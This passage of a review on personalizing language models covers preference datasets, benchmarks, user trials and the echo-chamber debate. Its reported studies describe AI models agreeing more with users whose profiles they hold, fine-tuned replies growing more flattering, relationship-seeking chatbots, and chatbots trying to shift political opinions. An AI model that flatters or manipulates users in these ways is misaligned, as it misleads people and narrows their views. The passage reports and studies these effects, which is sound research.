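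To see how much this matters for training, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel PRISM's opening replies as if the rater cared about only one value, such as tradition. Even with these labels, the fine-tuned models barely moved toward the chosen value, and the judge preferred them to the original model only about half the time. They then replaced PRISM's replies with sets that one model wrote in a single pass, told to represent diverse values. That rate rose to between about 70% and 90%.

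Meta used this technique to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. The median person contributed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, several times as many as in PRISM. At least ten people judged the same replies for 2,582 of the prompts, so researchers can see directly where people disagree.

Eldagla and colleagues also found no benefit from personalization, even with more varied replies and more data per person, which should have given it a better chance. They used 200 people who had rated English conversations, with a median of 225 pairs each. The shared part of their model predicted about 67% of choices correctly, three points better than an off-the-shelf reward model. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, and restricting the test to the 37 people with at least 250 pairs made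 no difference. For new users, fitting a deviation to five choices lowered accuracy by 1.2 points because the model was fitting noise.

This result is hard to reconcile with the survey, in which people clearly differed. Perhaps most choices in ordinary conversations depend on qualities nearly everyone wants, such as a clear and specific answer, and only a few depend on values. The survey was designed to isolate those few. It is also possible that a different way of representing the replies would work better, since this test used the same general-purpose reward model as the PRISM test.

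*Personalized RewardBench*, by Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), ensures that the replies differ in ways that matter to the user. It starts from real questions and lists of what each asker wanted. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote one reply that met those wishes and another that avoided meeting them. The best reward model, also Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right reply 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject area. Reward models trained for personalization scored 49% to 68%, and variational preference learning beat the pooled model in two of three areas.

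These scores are weaker evidence about personal taste than the benchmark's name suggests. The people who asked the questions never rated the replies. In the main comparison, the off-the-shelf models, including the winner, received no information about the user, so they could succeed only where personal wishes overlapped with general quality. Human checkers did rate the rejected replies somewhat lower for helpfulness, at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, versus 4.9 to 5.0 for the others.

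### Asking the same people again

Predicting old ratings is still an indirect test. A user cares whether the personalized model writes better replies, and the most direct evidence on this comes from *PRISM-X*, by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026). In September 2025 they brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries to compare four models without knowing which was which:

- a generic model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1;
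- the same model after fine-tuning on everyone's PRISM ratings together;
- a version fine-tuned on the same ratings with a user vector for each participant;
- a Llama model whose prompt described the participant, based on demographics alone or with a summary of their preferences.

Both fine-tuned versions learned directly from the choices, without a separate reward model. Each participant held four sets of conversations, three on the original PRISM themes and one on emotional wellbeing, and talked to all four models side by side.

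| Model | Favorite after the first reply | Rating after the conversation, relative to the generic model (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with user vectors | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted with user information | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Fine-tuning on human ratings helped, and three-quarters of the improvement came from pooled ratings. The user vectors added about 1.5 points out of 100, a small but statistically significant gain. When participants ranked the models after talking to them, the two fine-tuned versions did not differ significantly. No one tested the model with another participant's vector, so even the small gain may come partly from differences in training rather than from a better fit to the person.

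Old data is unlikely to be the main reason the gain was so small. When participants were shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Kirk and colleagues suggest instead that people have many preferences in common, or that the pooled model already adapts to users indirectly. It could do so because people who ask about different things may also want different kinds of answers, which a model can learn from the prompts alone. Prompting did poorly with small models and simple prompts, but Kirk and colleagues expect it to work better with leading models.

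Participants chose replies partly for their length. The fine-tuned models' first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one, and every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. After adjusting for length, the version with user vectors still beat the generic model, while the pooled version lost more of its lead. Fine-tuning also made replies more specific, more flattering and more inclined to treat the user as a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to replies with each of these traits, and specificity had the largest effect.

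The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant based on their survey answers. These simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the real people did, so they can help a developer choose between methods. They were much worse at predicting individual preferences. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it picked the same favorite as the real participant 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it was given transcripts of the participant's actual conversations, it picked the same favorite 40% of the time. The participants' own ratings and rankings, collected in the same session, agreed on a favorite 69% of the time. The order of the models also affected the simulated users, who ranked the first one best in 45% of trials and the last one best in 7%. Real people ranked the model in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time.

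## Echo chambers and other risks: the argument and the trials

Real users have so far gained little from personalization, but the main warnings about it concern what would happen if it worked well. Kirk and colleagues (2023) set out the risks in a preprint, *Personalisation within bounds*, before chatbots such as ChatGPT adapted to individual users. After ChatGPT had gained a memory, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) revised the analysis in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

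### Benefits and risks in pairs

Kirk and colleagues distinguish three things a model can adapt to. Adapting to style means matching the length, formality or technical level a user likes. Adapting to knowledge means using facts about the user, such as what a student has already learned. Adapting to values means reflecting the user's ideology or moral outlook. Fears about echo chambers mainly concern values, since a model can learn to be brief without hiding any opinions.

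Most of the benefits they expect come with a matching risk. The 2024 version lists them roughly as follows:

| Level | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Faster results with fewer prompts | Unpaid work giving feedback |
| Individual | More useful answers | Dependence on the model |
| Individual | Respect for the user's values | Reinforcement of the user's biases |
| Individual | Control over how the model behaves | Profiling and stereotyping |
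| Individual | Empathy and companionship | Unhealthy attachment, treating the model as human |
| Individual | | Loss of privacy |
| Society | Better service for marginalized groups | A wider gap between people with and without access |
| Society | Representation of diverse views | Polarization and echo chambers |
| Society | Wider participation in shaping models | Malicious use, such as targeted manipulation |
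| Society | Higher productivity | Job losses |
| Society | | Environmental costs |

The same feature often produces both a benefit and a risk. A very useful model is easy to depend on, and a model that seems to understand its users encourages them to reveal more. Kirk and colleagues expect effects on individuals to add up, so that widespread individual bias becomes polarization in society. They don't rank the risks by likelihood or severity.

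Unlike the preprint, the 2024 version lists respect for a user's values as a separate benefit, set against the risk of reinforcing bias. It also adds a caveat that a model fitted to someone's feedback may not serve what that person would endorse on reflection. The political limits are looser too. The preprint suggested that models might express different political views only "within the limits of liberal democratic values", which would rule out fascism. The 2024 version leaves each developer to decide whether to allow far-right or far-left models.

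### The echo-chamber argument

The echo chamber argument is that a model that learns from a user's approval will give that user content they agree with. The user would then see fewer opposing views and grow surer of their own. If millions of people used such models, they would lose the shared information and common ground that public debate needs.

Only the link from approval to agreement is supported by evidence about language models. Kirk and colleagues point out that WebGPT mostly accepted the assumptions in its users' questions, and that later models trained on human feedback tended to repeat users' opinions back to them (sycophancy). Those systems learned from pooled feedback, so a model doesn't have to be personalized to be sycophantic.

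Personalization can make it worse because the reward no longer averages over people who disagree. Suppose half of all users prefer answers favoring rent control by one unit of reward, and the other half prefer answers against it by the same amount. A pooled reward model scores both kinds of answer equally, so a policy that starts out evenly split stays evenly split. With a personalized reward model and a drift penalty (β) of 0.5, each user gets an answer favoring their own side 88% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds of getting such an answer are about 22,000 to 1 in favor.

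How strongly personalization creates echo chambers depends on what people reward and what the model can learn. A user who likes to hear both sides would train a balanced model. In the PRISM data, the personal part of a reward model barely helped predict anyone's choices, so a model personalized that way would create only a weak echo chamber.

The claim that users see less and less comes from work on recommender systems, which pick videos, products or news for each person. People can rate only what such a system shows them, so it may never collect evidence that they would have liked something else. A chatbot could have the same problem if its replies are too alike, but its user can ask for the best case for the opposing view at any time. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) defends personalization but warns that chatbots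 could narrow people's views faster than recommender systems do, because they also interpret and summarize information.

Kirk and colleagues rely on analogy to argue that personalization could harden opinions and erode common ground. They cite research on social media feeds that favor agreeable posts, on users who overestimate how many people share their views, and on forums whose members radicalized one another. Unlike a forum, a private chatbot has no other members who could radicalize the user. Researchers also disagree about whether feeds create echo chambers. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) list randomized trials that found echo chambers in recommender systems, but they also list studies with opposing findings and note that systematic reviews have reached no definite conclusion.

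### Limits set by law, providers and users

Kirk and colleagues propose limiting these risks with three tiers of rules, set by the law, the provider and the user. A lower tier can't override a higher one. If someone wants a chatbot that gives bomb-making advice, tells "anti-woke" jokes and keeps its answers short, the law rules out the advice, the provider decides whether to allow the jokes, and the user decides the length of the answers. Providers would probably have to enforce the upper tiers separately from the user's reward model, because fitting that model to one person can make it worse at judging safety (the personalization tax).

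These tiers can block extreme content, but fragmentation can happen without it. Suppose two neighbors ask whether immigration lowers wages. One hears only about studies that found a loss, and the other only about studies that found none. Both answers are legal, polite and accurate about the studies they cite, and both neighbors are satisfied. The tiers apply to each answer separately, so they can't catch a problem that is visible only when someone compares the two.

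The preprint contains a possible remedy. It lets providers require behaviors as well as ban them, and one of its examples is a rule that models present several viewpoints on contentious questions, such as whether to legalize cannabis. But the rule is optional, and a provider whose users like agreement has a commercial reason not to adopt it. The 2024 version omits this example and allows providers to set different political limits. If they do, people could sort themselves by provider and grow further apart in their views even without personalization. As the preprint acknowledges, anyone with enough skill and computing power can build a personalized chatbot on an open model, which makes any limits harder to enforce.

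### How pooled training can narrow opinion

Avoiding personalization doesn't guarantee a variety of views either. Qiu and colleagues argue that a model trained on everyone's feedback can become a single echo chamber for the whole public. The model learns beliefs from its users and repeats them. Users take this as independent confirmation and grow more confident, and developers train the next version on what those users write.

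They put this into a mathematical model with N − 1 users and one chatbot, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user receives a stream of noisy evidence and combines it with the chatbot's estimate, which the chatbot has built from the users' own estimates. Let λ₁ be the weight the chatbot gives to each user's stated belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the chatbot's, where 1 means as much as one's own. If

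(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

then the group never settles on the truth, however much evidence arrives, because everybody keeps counting the same evidence again. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough.

Qiu and colleagues say that personalization would only replace the one large chamber with a small one for each user. But under their formula, with a single user, λ₁ × λ₂ alone has to exceed 1, so either the user or the chatbot must give the other's belief more weight than its own. That condition is hard to meet, although a personalized chatbot would give its one user far more weight than a pooled model gives anybody. Separate chambers could also settle on different errors, which would preserve some variety of opinion but reduce common ground.

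The formula leaves out conversations between users and gives the chatbot no independent evidence. The researchers acknowledge that fact-checking and knowledge from other sources could move people back toward the truth. In their simulation, 100 language-model agents repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarized the agents' own views, and opinion ended up near one extreme on all four topics tested.

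Their evidence from real people is weaker. They analyzed a year of conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT, and measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in the users' messages were. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at each of three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Over the whole year, however, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two results were statistically significant. Something else may have changed on the same dates, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

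Gârbacea cites similar findings, including a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. Gârbacea concludes that neither pooling nor unlimited personalization is safe, and proposes that models adapt freely in style, tone and level of detail but keep factual accuracy and safety information the same for everyone. On value-laden topics, a model would satisfy the user's preferences as far as possible while still showing a range of viewpoints.

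This proposal deals with the two neighbors more directly than the three tiers do, because it makes variety a condition of personalizing political answers. Gârbacea adds that many people don't want to live in a filter bubble, and that a model could learn this preference too. But the paper doesn't test the idea, and it leaves open how to measure variety, how much to require and who would enforce the requirement.

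### Does knowing the user make a model more agreeable?

Several groups have tested whether models agree more with users they have information about. All of them supplied that information through the prompt or a memory feature, not through a personalized reward model. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave five models personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum and measured how often the advice avoided saying the person asking had done anything wrong.

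Adding a memory profile, a summary of what the student had told the chatbot, raised this kind of agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. Some of the increase may have little to do with the user, since adding artificial conversations made Llama 4 Scout 15% more agreeable and Gemini 9% more agreeable.

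Later tests also suggest that stored profiles increase sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement in all of them, by 7 percentage points on average. Related conversation without a profile raised it by only about 2 points, and a long conversation between the profile and the question weakened the profile's effect. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems across five models and found that models with a memory system were more sycophantic than models that reread the old chats. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from the conversation. Perhaps a summary keeps a user's opinions and drops the context that would qualify them.

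Jain and colleagues also tested political explanations, which are closer to the echo-chamber worry. Participants rated how well explanations from two of the models reflected their own views. Access to a participant's chats made a model's explanations match their views more closely when the model had inferred their politics correctly than when it had not, by 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. The ratings measure whether an explanation leaned toward the participant's views, but not whether it left out opposing views.

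In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT four typically Republican or four typically Democratic opinions on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programs, through either its memory or its custom instructions, and then asked it about other subjects. When the opinions were in the custom instructions and the question was how to improve America, ChatGPT suggested border barriers to the Republican persona and automatic voter registration and clean energy to the Democratic one. Its choice of news stories showed no political pattern, and its answers about the effects of climate change were similar for both personas.

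The test was small, with one answer per persona to most questions, and it involved no real users. By the researchers' measure of shared words, the Republican persona's memory-based answers overlapped no more with its answers based on custom instructions (0.23) than with the Democratic persona's memory-based answers (0.24). So the political differences come from the researchers' reading of the answers, and some could be due to chance.

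### Trials with users

Agreeable answers matter more if they change what people think or do. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested whether personal information makes a chatbot more persuasive. In three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, chatbots tried to persuade participants of an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers personalized the chatbots by prompting, by fine-tuning, and with a personalized reward model that picked the most promising of several candidate replies. Depending on the method, the chatbot or reward model was given the participant's initial opinion, their reasons for it, and up to nine facts about their background and politics.

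Personalization added 0.43 percentage points to the average change of opinion, and no method of personalization added more than 1 point. By comparison, a simple instruction to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points, and an instruction to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. This is reassuring about targeted manipulation, at least within a single conversation. It is weaker evidence about echo chambers, because the reward model scored replies by how much they would change the user's mind, not by how much the user would like them. The researchers also did not measure whether people met a wider or narrower range of views.

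Two longer trials followed people for several days or weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a version of Llama 3.1 every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to vary how strongly its behavior encouraged a relationship with the user. They also personalized the model for some participants by giving it access to their earlier chats.

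Participants clearly noticed the memory, but it had no significant effect on how engaging, likable or helpful they found the model, or on their wellbeing. It moved them 3 points on a 100-point scale toward seeing the model as a friend instead of a tool, and 4.5 points toward feeling that AI seems conscious. Relationship-seeking behavior produced larger shifts of 14.5 and 11 points. Participants found relationship-seeking models more personalized even without any memory.

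The trial also raises a problem for any reward model trained on immediate approval. In the first conversation, participants found relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than models that avoided relationships. By the twentieth, the gap had fallen to 4 points. Yet people who talked to relationship-seeking models felt sadder when conversations ended and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. A personalized reward model could learn a user's first reaction perfectly and still lead to responses the user likes less over time. The reported outcomes do not include exposure to other views, although half of the participants discussed UK policy.

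*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial that focused mainly on personalization. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a chatbot for advice about their relationships. The first group's chatbot had no information about them, the second group's had summaries of earlier sessions, and the third group's had a profile based on a long survey. The researchers put this information in the prompt.

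With repeated use, all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and rated it as more competent and useful, whether or not it was personalized. Average closeness was 4.16 without personalization, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey profile, and the differences were not significant. The trial tested over-reliance by checking whether people accepted impossible suggestions, and personalization didn't make them accept more.

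After the first session, both personalized groups were less willing to follow the chatbot's advice than the group without personalization. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so the instructions on how to personalize may be the cause. People in the memory group also came to reveal personal details at a faster rate, though they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate.

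The trial measured how comfortable participants were asking other people for advice, but not their exposure to other views. After five days, participants without personalization and those in the memory group had become less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts. The survey group had no such drop for friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot drawing on a large file of personal data seems more like a machine, and so is less likely to replace human advisers. Because all the participants used a chatbot every day, the drop in the other groups could also come from spending a week thinking about difficult relationships.
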